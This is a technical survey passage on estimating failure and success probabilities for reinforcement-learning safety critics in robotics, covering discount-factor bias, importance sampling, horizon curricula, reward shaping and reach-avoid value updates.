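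Multi-step returns do not change the learned probability when the data comes from the fixed policy being evaluated. In policy optimisation they can bias it, because the *n* steps include exploratory actions. Suppose the delivery robot, while exploring, crouches half the times it wobbles. Targets that run to the end of each episode would then give a safety probability of 0.74 when the robot is steady, although the maximum is 0.83.

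Multi-step returns make the most sense in long tasks, where errors from one-step updates can build up. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes this build-up in off-policy learning and cites recent methods that shorten the effective horizon. These methods address goal-reaching in general, so they don't show how accurate a multi-step estimate of a safety probability would be.

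### Choosing where runs start

If a robot wobbles once in 100,000 steps, runs that start steady contain almost no information about wobbling. Starting half of the runs in a wobble solves this without changing the probability of falling from either the steady or the wobbling state. Fontanari and colleagues used random starting states for this purpose, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on hardware.

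The learner must keep the estimates for different starting states separate. If half of the original delivery robot's runs start steady and half start wobbling, half of all runs end in a fall, but the probability of a fall from steady is still 1/3. With a neural network, the choice of starting states also determines where the estimates are accurate. Very short runs from chosen states can bring back the off-policy mix of data that makes estimates grow without limit.

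A monitor mainly needs accurate estimates near its threshold, so starting runs there should be more efficient than spreading them evenly. Viability Boundary Optimal Control, which Fontanari and colleagues describe as more data-efficient than standard worst-case methods, finds states on the edge of the safe set and trains a network to represent that edge. The method works only for robots whose motors can drive every joint independently. It also ignores disturbances, which makes the edge sharp, whereas a safety probability usually changes gradually.

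*Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) instead looks for states that a learned value function puts on the wrong side of the boundary and uses them for further training. A similar method for safety probabilities could look for states on the wrong side of 0.99, but deciding which side a state is on would take thousands of runs. Fontanari and colleagues suggest concentrating training where the network is furthest from its targets, but they haven't tested this.

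### Growing the horizon

Shorter tasks are easier to complete by chance. The untrained patrolling robot survives ten steps in 35% of runs, so it can start learning almost immediately. If it then reaches a survival probability of 0.99 per step, it will survive 100 steps in 37% of runs. A horizon curriculum therefore starts with short tasks and lengthens them as training progresses.

*h1* (2025) proves that such a curriculum can cut the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of the task. The proof assumes a simplified model of a language model that has to get a series of steps right, and a curriculum that moves to the next length only once the learner has mastered the current one.

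*Classical State Preparation for Variational Quantum Algorithms via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a simpler schedule on an agent that builds quantum circuits. The agent trains with a quarter of the full episode length for the first quarter of training, half the length until the midpoint, and the full length after that. The schedule helped most when there were many possible circuits and few simulations. Both works deal with the same difficulty of finding a first success, though neither estimates a safety probability.

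A growing horizon biases the estimate unless the state includes the remaining time. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes curricula in which a run scores 0 if it reaches its current step limit before finishing the task. The value is then the probability of success within that limit, so an old estimate is too low once the limit increases.

If the remaining time is part of the state, each horizon has its own correct probability, as *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows for reach-avoid problems. Estimates for short horizons then stay valid and serve as targets for longer ones. The policy can also keep what it learned about short horizons when the best action depends on the time left, as with the robot that can cling to the wall.

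### Training for maximal safety first

A designer often wants the policy that performs best among those that are safe enough, rather than the safest one. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested a staged approach to finding such a policy on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target among obstacles within 15 steps. The vehicle received a safety reward only at the end, and only if it had reached the target.

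The first stage of training started the vehicle from random states, with a reward for success so large that cost mattered little. The second stage started it from its real starting state. The final stage adjusted the reward until about 60% of runs succeeded, using 1,000 test runs after each episode to measure the success rate. The first two stages give the learner successes to build on before cost begins to matter.

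The resulting policies worked, but dynamic programming on a grid found policies with lower costs in three of the four environments. In the environment with scattered round obstacles, for example, the average cost of a successful run was 9.31 with reinforcement learning and 7.04 with dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning took 91 to 132 minutes, while dynamic programming took less than two minutes for each reward setting but needed several attempts to find the right one.

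Schmid and colleagues suspect that the staged training made the policies too cautious. In one environment, the most efficient route passed through a narrow gap, and the learned policy never used it. A learner that starts from the safest policy may settle on a nearby solution and never find a more efficient but riskier one. They didn't train without the stages, so the experiment doesn't show how much the stages helped or hurt.

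The caution is harmless and the third stage is unnecessary if a designer wants only the maximal safety probability. The third stage changes the policy, so an estimate from the earlier stages no longer applies to the final policy. The critic's output isn't a probability at any stage because it combines cost with success. A designer who needs a probability has to train a separate estimate for the final policy.

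### Making failures more common

The remaining option is to make failures more frequent in the simulator. Suppose the delivery robot now falls only if a strong push hits it during a wobble, which happens in one wobble out of 1,000. It falls before delivering in about 0.1% of runs, so estimating that probability to within 10% takes 100,000 runs. If the simulator pushes it in 30% of wobbles instead, it falls in 23% of runs, which gives plenty of failures but the wrong probability.

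Importance sampling corrects the result by weighting each run by its probability under the real conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. In the example, each push multiplies the weight by 0.001/0.3, and each wobble without a push multiplies it by 0.999/0.7. The expected weighted average is again 0.1%, and about 480 runs now give a relative error of 10%.

Making failures more frequent doesn't always make the estimate more precise. If the simulator pushes the robot in half of its wobbles, the robot falls more often, but the same precision takes about 50,000 runs. Each wobble without a push now doubles the run's weight, so rare runs with many wobbles dominate the average. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare harmful outputs, describes how an estimate can collapse if the altered conditions make some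 likely routes to failure too rare, even though failures are more frequent overall.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights with a defensive mixture, in which some runs use the real conditions. If half of the robot's runs use the real push probability and half use 0.5, no weight can exceed 2. The number of runs needed falls from about 50,000 to about 1,800. A well-chosen push probability would require fewer runs, but a designer rarely knows the best one in advance.

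*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) addresses that problem by using a fast approximate model to find where failures are likely. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into a series of more common events. A fall might require a slight tilt, then a severe one, then a loss of balance. If each has a probability of 0.1 given the one before, and the estimates are independent, about 8,100 runs in total give a relative error of 10%, compared with 100,000 for direct simulation.

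Computing importance weights requires knowing how likely each disturbance is. Even without knowing which disturbances will topple the robot, a designer usually knows these probabilities in a simulator, but not on real hardware.

Replay buffers can introduce the same bias in a way that is harder to notice. If a program draws recorded falls three times as often as recorded recoveries, the original delivery robot seems to fall in 75% of its wobbles, and the estimate for the steady state drops from 0.67 to 0.57. Drawing all transitions from the wobbling state more often, whatever their outcome, would avoid this bias.

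Each temporal-difference update needs only the importance weight of one transition, so the weights don't have to be multiplied over a whole run. If the simulator adds pushes to half of the wobbles, about 100 simulated wobbles are enough to estimate, to within 10%, the chance that a single wobble leads to a fall. But the added pushes also change how often the robot visits each state, so a neural network trained this way is again learning off-policy.

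## Keeping a discount factor and accounting for its bias

Most people who train a safety critic keep the discount factor below 1. This makes the Bellman update a contraction again and removes the false solutions caused by waiting, but the critic's output is no longer exactly the safety probability. The size of the error depends mainly on how the discount factor compares with the length of a run.

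The table shows this for a delivery robot that starts steady. A delivery after *k* steps counts as γᵏ in the delivery value, and a fall after *k* steps counts as the same amount in the failure value.

| Discount factor | Delivery value | Failure value | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.885 |
| 0.99 | 0.398 | 0.197 | 0.406 |
| 0.999 | 0.625 | 0.312 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

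Both values are too low. When a critic estimates success, this makes the robot look more dangerous than it is, so a monitor intervenes too often. Most published safety critics estimate failure instead, so their low values make the robot look safer than it is. If the monitor should intervene whenever the chance of a fall exceeds 0.25, a failure critic with a discount factor of 0.99 outputs 0.197 and the monitor lets the robot continue, although the true chance is 0.333.

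### The discount as a random stopping time

As in shortest-path theory, we can treat discounting as a random cutoff that ends the run with probability 1 − γ after each step. The run is still going after *k* steps with probability γ to the power *k*, which is the weight that discounting gives to an outcome at step *k*. The delivery value is therefore the probability that the robot delivers before the cutoff, and the failure value is the probability that it falls before then. At γ = 0.99, the cutoff comes first in 40.6% of runs, which is the remainder in the table. Reading the delivery value as the probability of success counts those runs as failures, and reading the failure value as the probability of failure counts them as successes. This is the same mistake as mislabelling runs that a simulator cuts short.

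Li and colleagues, whose safety critic can override a task policy, build their method on this reading. They want the probability of never failing. Let *g* be 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. Their discounted substitute for an action *u* in state *s* is

$$Q_\gamma^\pi(s,u) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\prod_{k=0}^{t} g(s_k)\right]$$

The product is 1 as long as the run has stayed safe, and (1 − γ)γ^t is the probability that the clock stops at step *t*. Summing over all possible stopping times therefore gives exactly the probability of no failure up to the moment the clock stops.

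The matching recursion is

$$Q_\gamma^\pi(s,u) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\,g(s)\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,V_\gamma^\pi(s')\,]$$

If the current state is safe, the clock stops now with probability 1 − γ and the run counts as a success. With probability γ, the run continues. This update is a contraction, and its only solution is the probability just described. Multiplying the perpetual-safety recursion by γ without adding the 1 − γ term would leave 0 as the only solution, because nothing else in the recursion supplies a positive value.

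Li and colleagues also prove that the substitute approaches the true perpetual safety as γ approaches 1. The chance of staying safe until step *t* never increases with *t*, and it converges to the chance of never failing. The substitute is a weighted average of these chances. The first *N* have a combined weight of at most *N*(1 − γ), so as γ approaches 1, the weight shifts to later terms, which are close to the limit. The proof gives no rate of convergence, because a system whose failures come late needs a larger *N*.

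They prove this for each fixed policy, but the best achievable value can behave differently when there are infinitely many options. Suppose a robot can choose a battery of any size and fails when the battery runs out. Whatever size it chooses, its probability of staying safe forever is 0. Yet for any discount factor below 1, a large enough battery brings the discounted substitute arbitrarily close to 1. This can't happen in a system with finitely many states and actions.

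The discounted probability is never below the true probability of staying safe forever, because surviving until a random time is easier than surviving forever. For the delivery robot, it is 0.803 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.688 with 0.999, while the true probability is 0.667. A filter that blocks actions scoring below a threshold is therefore too permissive if its designer treats the score as the probability of staying safe forever.

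For a system that runs indefinitely, though, the discounted value may be more useful. The patrolling robot's perpetual safety probability is 0 from both states, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted value is 0.67 from steady and 0.34 from wobbling, close to the robot's chances of surviving 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the values are 0.02 and 0.01. Raising the discount factor here brings the estimate closer to 0, which is correct but not useful, so the designer should choose a discount factor that matches the time horizon of interest and keep it.

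The speed-limit experiments used a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and covered two sets of tasks. In one, the robot had to run forwards or backwards as fast as it could without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 with a limit of 1.5, so about half of the targets were above the limit. The researchers trained on 100 target speeds and tested on 30 others. Their algorithm, ISDAC, kept violations near zero in both sets, but a baseline that limited the expected number of violations didn't get close to zero.

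These results support ISDAC as a way to control a robot, but they provide little evidence about whether its probability estimates are accurate. The researchers counted unsafe time steps but didn't compare the critic's output with observed failure rates or report the discount they used for safety. A speed limit is an easy case for a discounted critic, since a runner that accelerates too hard breaks the limit almost immediately. ISDAC also trains two critics and uses the lower safety estimate, which may offset some of the optimism.

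### Where favouring early arrival helps

Discounting favours policies that reach the goal quickly, which is sometimes what the designer wants. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a backup policy to return a vehicle to a small region where a simple controller can provably keep it safe. A filter allows an action only if the backup policy would still get the vehicle there within a fixed time. A faster backup policy reaches the region in time from more states, so the filter interferes less.

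Their safe-arrival value uses the recursion

$$Q(x,u) = b(x) + \beta\,c(x)\,Q(x',\pi(x'))$$

where β is the discount, *b* is 1 in the target region, *c* is 1 in states that are neither in the target region nor a failure, and *x′* is the next state. The vehicle's motion is deterministic, so each run has one outcome. If it reaches the target safely after *N* steps, the value is β to the power *N*. If it fails first or never arrives, the value is 0.

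The discount therefore changes the size of the values, but a state's value is still positive if and only if the policy succeeds from it. The designer can also calculate the arrival time from the value. At a discount factor of 0.99, a value of at least 0.134 means the policy arrives within 200 steps.

Discounting also removes the tie in the example of the robot with a wait action. The best action now always reduces the shortest possible arrival time by one step, so a policy that picks the action with the highest exact value must arrive.

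Yun and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled vehicle and a simulated quadrotor. For the wheeled vehicle, the learned backup policy could recover from 33% of a reference set of states, compared with 23% for a hand-designed one. For the quadrotor, which had to stay below a ceiling while flying a vertical loop, the corresponding share of relevant states rose from 60% to 84%, and near the ceiling from 35.5% to 69.3%. Every test run of the full method was safe. The filter guarantees safety by simulating the backup manoeuvre with a known model, so an error in the learned value can make the filter restrictive but not unsafe.

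Discounting preserves the set of successful states, but on a long task those states can be hard to identify. With a discount factor of 0.99, a safe arrival after 1,000 steps has a value of about 0.00004, which no ordinary network can reliably distinguish from 0.

Under random dynamics, the safe-arrival value keeps its definition and recursion but loses the property that makes it attractive, although Yun and colleagues write that it extends naturally. With randomness, a positive value means only that success is possible, which is true of almost every state of a robot under Gaussian noise. Because discounting favors speed, the learner can also choose the wrong action. Suppose a steady delivery robot can walk, which succeeds with probability 0.667, or dash, which delivers at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, dashing has a value of 0.594 and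 walking only 0.398, so the learner dashes. It walks only if the discount factor is above about 0.9983.

### The safety critics of 2020

Many later safety critics follow the pattern of three methods from 2020. All three learn the discounted probability of failure using only a signal that a failure has occurred.

SQRL, by Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trains its critic in a setting where failures are tolerable and then uses it to restrict a policy that is learning a harder task. The critic's recursion is

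$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,Q(s',a')\,]$$

where *I* is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The policy may take only actions that score below a threshold, which is 0.1 by default.

The default discount of 0.7 is very low. A fall that is certain to happen in seven steps scores 0.7 to the power 7, or 0.08, which is low enough to pass the threshold. In the navigation task, where the discount was 0.65, a certain failure six steps away would also pass. Episodes of the four-legged robot lasted up to 500 steps, so anything beyond the next 1% or so of an episode had little effect on the critic's estimate. For the steady delivery robot, a discount of 0.7 gives a failure value of 0.008, about a fortieth of the true 0.333.

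SQRL still worked. The four-legged robot fell in about 5% of episodes while it learned to run faster, roughly a third of the rate without the critic. In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal beyond two pits of lava. It went around them with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the narrow bridge between them with a threshold of 0.2. The delivery robot example suggests why such a short-sighted critic can be useful. With a discount factor of 0.7, the robot's failure value is 0.35 when it is wobbling and 0.008 when it is steady, so a threshold of 0.1 separates the two states. The critic detects imminent failure, and its threshold doesn't correspond to an accepted level of risk. The threshold is a setting to tune together with the discount factor, as Srinivasan and colleagues did for each task.

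The difference matters for their safety proof, which bounds only the discounted chance of failure. The proof also has a gap. It assumes that any action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, and concludes that the critic will reject such actions. But the critic multiplies that probability by the discount, which can bring it below the threshold. At the default settings, an action with a 14% chance of immediate failure and no later risk scores 0.098 and passes.

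Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, keep the same recursion but hand control to a separate recovery policy when the critic's score is too high. They note that with a discount of 1 and episodes that end at the first violation, the critic would estimate the exact probability of a future violation, but they still chose lower discounts. In their plots of the critic for navigation tasks, a higher discount gave earlier warning near obstacles, but too high a discount spread the estimated risk across so much of the map that safe and unsafe states looked alike.

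The critic's predictions may have been partly correct, even though they look like an instability. The plots show the critic after training on recorded data but before the agent had practised the task. An untrained policy that wanders for long enough will probably hit a wall from almost any starting point, just as the patrolling robot always falls eventually. A discount hides this by giving little weight to distant collisions, whereas a target set or a time limit would address the cause.

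Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times on a surgical robot. The discount and threshold were tuned for Recovery RL and then reused for the competing methods, including SQRL, which may have widened the gap. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. A strong discount would cause such failures by making the critic detect danger too late, but a poor recovery policy would produce the same result.

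### Overestimating failure on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, push the estimate in the other direction by adding a term to the training loss. The term raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. An action that the policy would choose but has rarely tried therefore gets a high risk estimate until more data lower it. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, this method cut the failure rate during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. Some failures still occurred when the researchers set the permitted rate to zero, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate.

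Deliberately overestimating the probability of failure counteracts the discount's underestimate, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel. The discount's error depends on how far away failures are, while the deliberate overestimate depends on how much the policy differs from the data. In a state with plenty of data and a distant failure, the discount's underestimate is left almost entirely uncorrected.

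The paper's bound on the failure probability after a policy update shows another cost of a high discount. The bound starts from the permitted failure rate and adds the sampling error. It then subtracts the critic's average overestimate, divided by 1 − γ, and adds a penalty for changing the policy:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\gamma\, c\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and *c* is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. The penalty grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, a common choice, and the paper's worst-case value of 2 for *c*, the overestimate would have to exceed 28 to keep the failure rate within the permitted limit, which is impossible for a critic whose estimates can't exceed 1. δ would have to be about 200 times smaller before the guarantee could apply. So the bound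 is weakest at high discount factors, where the estimate itself is most accurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also define the failure probability without a discount, but their proof relies on inequalities for discounted totals.

### Why no discount suits every system

Researchers who train agents on temporal-logic rules have studied whether a designer can choose a discount factor once, high enough that the learner always finds the safest policy. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "keep returning to the charger forever and never fall".

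A common way to reward the robot for following that rule is to give each visit to the charger a small probability of ending the run with a reward of 1. This discounts per visit instead of per step. Suppose one route lets the robot circulate forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise blocks it before its first visit. Another route carries a 1% risk of a fall on every lap, so the robot is sure to fall eventually. If each visit ends the run with probability 0.1, the second route has an expected reward of 0.908 and looks better than the first, which has 0.9. If the ending probability is 0.01, the second route's expected reward drops to 0.497, and the learner correctly chooses the first.

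The reward is faithful, meaning that the best policy for the reward is also best for the rule, only if the ending probability is small enough. Here it must be below about 0.09, but if the risk per lap were 0.1%, it would have to be below about 0.009. The threshold depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

Redesigning the reward can't remove this dependence. Suppose a steady robot can either walk or dash. If it walks, it delivers with probability *p* at each step and otherwise stays steady. If it dashes, it delivers with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise falls. Suppose someone has fixed a reward for every transition, and a discount factor below 1, without knowing *p* or *q*.

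If *p* and *q* are both above 0, however small, walking is the only right choice because it eventually delivers with certainty, so its discounted value must be higher than that of dashing. Discounted values change smoothly with the transition probabilities, so the value of walking must still be at least as high when *p* and *q* are exactly 0. But walking then never delivers and dashing always does, so dashing must have the strictly higher value. No choice of rewards and discount meets both conditions, because the chance of reaching a target can jump when a transition probability rises from 0 and smoothly changing values can't reproduce that jump. Therefore, no general method can turn "reach the target" into a discounted reward and keep the same best policies in every system.

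This is consistent with the limit result of Li and colleagues, which applies as the discount factor rises in a fixed system, whereas the impossibility proof fixes the discount factor and varies the system. In any one finite system, there is a threshold above which the best discounted policy is also the best undiscounted one. For the robot that can dash, the threshold is 0.9983. If walking took ten times as long, with the same 2/3 chance of delivery, it would be 0.9998. A slow enough robot would have a threshold above any discount factor chosen in advance.

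A designer who accepts a nearly optimal policy needs to know much less. Discounting lowers the value of the best policy by at most 1 − γ times the expected length of its runs, and it never raises the value of any other policy. The policy that is best under discounting therefore has a true value within that amount of the optimum. The designer can bound this loss with a rough upper limit on run length, without knowing individual transition probabilities.

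### Choosing a discount and raising it

The same inequality gives a starting point for choosing the discount. If runs last *L* steps on average, the bias is at most (1 − γ)*L*. To keep it below ε, set

$$\gamma \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L}$$

For the delivery robot, *L* is 67.3, so an error of at most 0.01 requires a discount of about 0.99985. Designers often match 1/(1 − γ) to the length of a run instead. This would give a discount of 0.985 and a delivery value of 0.33, half the true probability. To keep the error within one percentage point, 1/(1 − γ) has to be about a hundred times the length of a run. If some runs never end, *L* is infinite and the rule doesn't apply. The designer then has to treat the discount as a horizon or add a real time limit.

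Training two critics on the same data, one for success and one for failure, gives a direct measure of the bias. The true chance of success lies between the success value, which counts unfinished runs as failures, and 1 minus the failure value, which counts them as successes. For the delivery robot, the range is 0.398 to 0.803 at a discount of 0.99, and 0.625 to 0.688 at 0.999. These limits hold for exact values, but a network adds errors. If the two outputs add up to more than 1 in some state, at least one of the critics is wrong there. Both critics have to evaluate the same policy, because values based on the best action for success and values based on the best action for safety describe different behaviour.

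A high discount makes some mistakes slow to correct. If the delivery robot can wait and its estimates start at 1, the exact update takes about 400 rounds to bring the estimate for steady down to 2/3 at a discount of 0.999, and about 2,700 at 0.99985. Training at a low discount first and raising it in stages therefore makes sense, with each stage starting from the previous network. A delivery value rises with the discount, so if the old values are exact, they are slightly too low for the new stage and approach the right solution from below, even if the robot can wait. Li and colleagues' substitute for perpetual safety approaches its own limit from above. Yun and colleagues say that methods based on distances to failure need a gradually rising discount to learn stably, and they count this as a drawback of those methods.

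The changes in value between stages show whether the schedule is working. Once 1/(1 − γ) is well above the length of a run, the bias shrinks about tenfold each time 1 − γ does. The delivery robot's value is 0.398 at γ = 0.99, 0.625 at 0.999, 0.662 at 0.9999 and 0.666 at 0.99999, so the changes are 0.227, 0.037 and 0.004. When the changes are smaller than the error the monitor can tolerate, there is no reason to raise γ further.

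If the steps stop shrinking, failures may come later than the designer assumed, or a policy still in training may have changed between stages. The network may also be unstable, in which case runs with different random seeds tend to give different estimates. Risk estimates that rise everywhere at once, as in the Recovery RL plots, can mean either instability or a policy that does eventually fail. Long simulated runs from a few of those states would distinguish the two.

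When training is unstable at a high discount factor, combining the estimates from two lower ones can give a better estimate than either alone. Near γ = 1 the bias is almost proportional to 1 − γ, so the designer can double the value at 0.999 and subtract the value at 0.998. For the delivery robot these values are 0.625 and 0.588, and the result is 0.662, which has an error of 0.005 instead of the 0.042 at γ = 0.999. The combination more than doubles any independent random error in the two estimates, so it helps only if the critics' random error is already smaller than the bias.

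## Adding denser signals without losing the probability

A 0-or-1 reward is 0 on almost every step, whatever the discount factor. A designer can add rewards for intermediate behavior, such as keeping well clear of obstacles. These often speed up learning, but with most of them the learned value is no longer the safety probability.

### Adding a bonus

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a learner. Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus of 0.01 for each step it begins in the steady state. A run that starts in that state has about 67 such steps, so the bonuses raise the robot's value there from 0.67 to 1.33. The half-speed robot has about 133 such steps, so its value is 2.0. Both robots still have a 2/3 chance of delivery, but recovering that chance from the value would require a separate estimate of the expected bonus.

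The bonus can also change the best policy. If the robot can wait, it collects the bonus forever by never delivering, however small the bonus is. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a case from Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

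### Rewarding a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds its change to each reward:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of added reward does so for all system dynamics and original rewards.

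Without a discount, the added rewards cancel along a run, except for the potentials at its two ends:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} [\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\,] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is 0 in every terminal state, shaping changes the total reward of every completed run from $s_0$ by −Φ($s_0$). For any policy whose runs all end, the safety probability from $s_0$ is therefore the shaped value plus Φ($s_0$).

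For the delivery robot, let Φ be 0.5 at steady, 0.2 at wobbling and 0 at both terminal states.

| Transition | Original reward | Change in Φ | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady to steady | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| steady to wobbling | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| steady to delivered | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| wobbling to steady | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| wobbling to fallen | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A wobble now has an immediate cost, which the robot gets back if it recovers. The Bellman equations become

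$$V'(\text{steady}) = 0.98\,V'(\text{steady}) + 0.01\,[V'(\text{wobbling}) - 0.3] + 0.01 \times 0.5$$

$$V'(\text{wobbling}) = 0.5\,[V'(\text{steady}) + 0.3] - 0.5 \times 0.2$$

The solutions are 0.167 and 0.133. Adding 0.5 and 0.2 gives 0.667 and 0.333, the correct probabilities. Shaped values can be negative, so a network that limits its output to between 0 and 1 must apply the limit after adding Φ.

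### The potential at the end of a run

If Φ isn't 0 in terminal states, the shaped value plus Φ equals the probability of success plus the average potential at the end of the run. A designer might naturally set Φ to 1 at delivered, since success is certain there. For a steady robot, the sum would then be 1.33.

The best policy can change too. Suppose Φ is the fraction of the corridor the robot has covered, and Φ keeps its value after a fall. Walking delivers with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a fall at the start. Sprinting delivers with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a fall 90% of the way along. The shaped value is 1.2 for walking and 1.45 for sprinting, so the learner picks sprinting, which is less safe.

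*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) proposed setting the potential of every terminal state to 0. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) breaks this rule to learn faster. When terminal potentials are 0, every run that misses the goal has the same total reward, however close it came. This is a drawback when searching for a policy, but estimating a probability requires it because every failure must count as 0.

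A run that the simulator cuts short hasn't reached a terminal state, so its last state keeps its normal potential. If the task has a time limit and the state includes a clock, the state where time runs out is terminal and its potential must be 0.

Even with correct endings, shaping can mislead a learner early on. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a navigation task with lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to lie between −1 and 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and gives an immediate shaping reward of 0.5, while a step towards the goal gives at most 0.12. The shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the run ends in lava or at the goal, but the learner's estimates can't reflect this after only a few steps.

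Without a discount, adding a constant to all non-terminal potentials changes only the reward on the last step of a run. Shifting the robot's potentials down by 1, to −0.5 and −0.8, would turn the penalty of 0.2 for a fall into a reward of 0.8. The learner would still converge to the correct probabilities, but if its estimates started at 0, it would at first prefer falling to recovering. A potential between 0 and 1 avoids this.

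### A good potential is a good first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, given the same experience, a Q-learner whose rewards are shaped with Φ makes the same updates as an unshaped one with Φ added to its starting estimates. With a table, it is therefore simpler to start the estimates at Φ and leave the rewards unchanged.

The equivalence also means that potential-based shaping adds no information beyond the designer's guess at the safety probability. In Monte Carlo regression, it subtracts a known number from each label, so the labels are as noisy as before. The ideal potential is the safety probability itself, which would make every shaped value 0. In practice, a rough estimate from a simpler model or an earlier critic can replace it.

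*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains potentials from models that process images and text. The best policy stays the same even if these potentials are inaccurate or change during training. If the potentials change, a program with a replay buffer should recompute the shaping rewards from the stored states, because differences between old and new potentials don't cancel.

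According to Klassen's slides, the guarantee without a discount also assumes that every policy eventually ends the run. The robot that can wait breaks this assumption. Giving steady a potential of 0.8 is equivalent to starting its estimate at 0.8, and the estimate then stays there. Keeping Φ below the true probability everywhere prevents this when the updates are exact. But Wiewiora warns that low starting values can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while high ones keep it polynomial in deterministic systems. It is therefore better to remove the end components first, or add a clock, and then choose a fairly high potential.

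Attempts to extend the guarantee to arbitrary bonuses have had mixed results. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a potential. Later work showed that this method can change the best policy, and proposed reducing the bonus to zero during training instead. For a safety probability, training must then continue after the bonus reaches zero until the bonus no longer affects the estimates.

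### Replacing the outcome with a margin

A safety margin *g*(*s*) is a signed distance to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is positive in safe states and negative in failure states. A run's score is its smallest margin, so a car that passes 3 centimetres from a wall scores much lower than one that passes 3 metres from it. A 0-or-1 reward would give both runs the same score.

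Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made this score learnable with the update

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\,\min\{\,g(s),\; \max_u V(s')\,\}$$

where *u* is the action and *s′* the state it leads to. The discount again acts as a random stopping time. If the run stops, its score is the current margin. Otherwise the score is the smaller of the current margin and the best score available from the next state. The update is a contraction, so Q-learning with a table converges.

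Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, added a target margin ℓ(*s*), which is positive inside the target set. With signs chosen so that positive means success, their update is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{\ell(s), g(s)\} + \gamma\,\min\{\,g(s),\; \max\{\ell(s),\; \max_u V(s')\}\,\}$$

The inner maximum is the larger of two scores, one for counting the current state as the arrival and one for continuing. The outer minimum makes the score negative if the system fails before it arrives.

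With no randomness and no discount, a positive value means that the system can succeed, but a discount can change the sign. The safety update can then wrongly mark a failing state as safe. For example, if a car's safety margin is 1 for ten steps and then −1 because it can't avoid a crash, the update gives it a value of 0.30 with γ = 0.9 and −0.81 with γ = 0.99. The reach-avoid update can instead mark a successful state as failing. If a car reaches its target safely in ten steps, with a target margin of −1 before arrival and 1 afterwards, its value is −0.30 with γ = 0.9 and 0.81 with γ = 0.99. Hsu and colleagues proved that the reach-avoid update never marks a failing state as successful, and that it misses fewer successful states as γ approaches 1.

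This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks. Hsu and colleagues measured how often a network predicted success but its policy failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game. They therefore recommend simulating the learned policy from the current state and using the outcome instead of the network's prediction. This reduced false successes to zero for the cars, assuming an accurate simulator.

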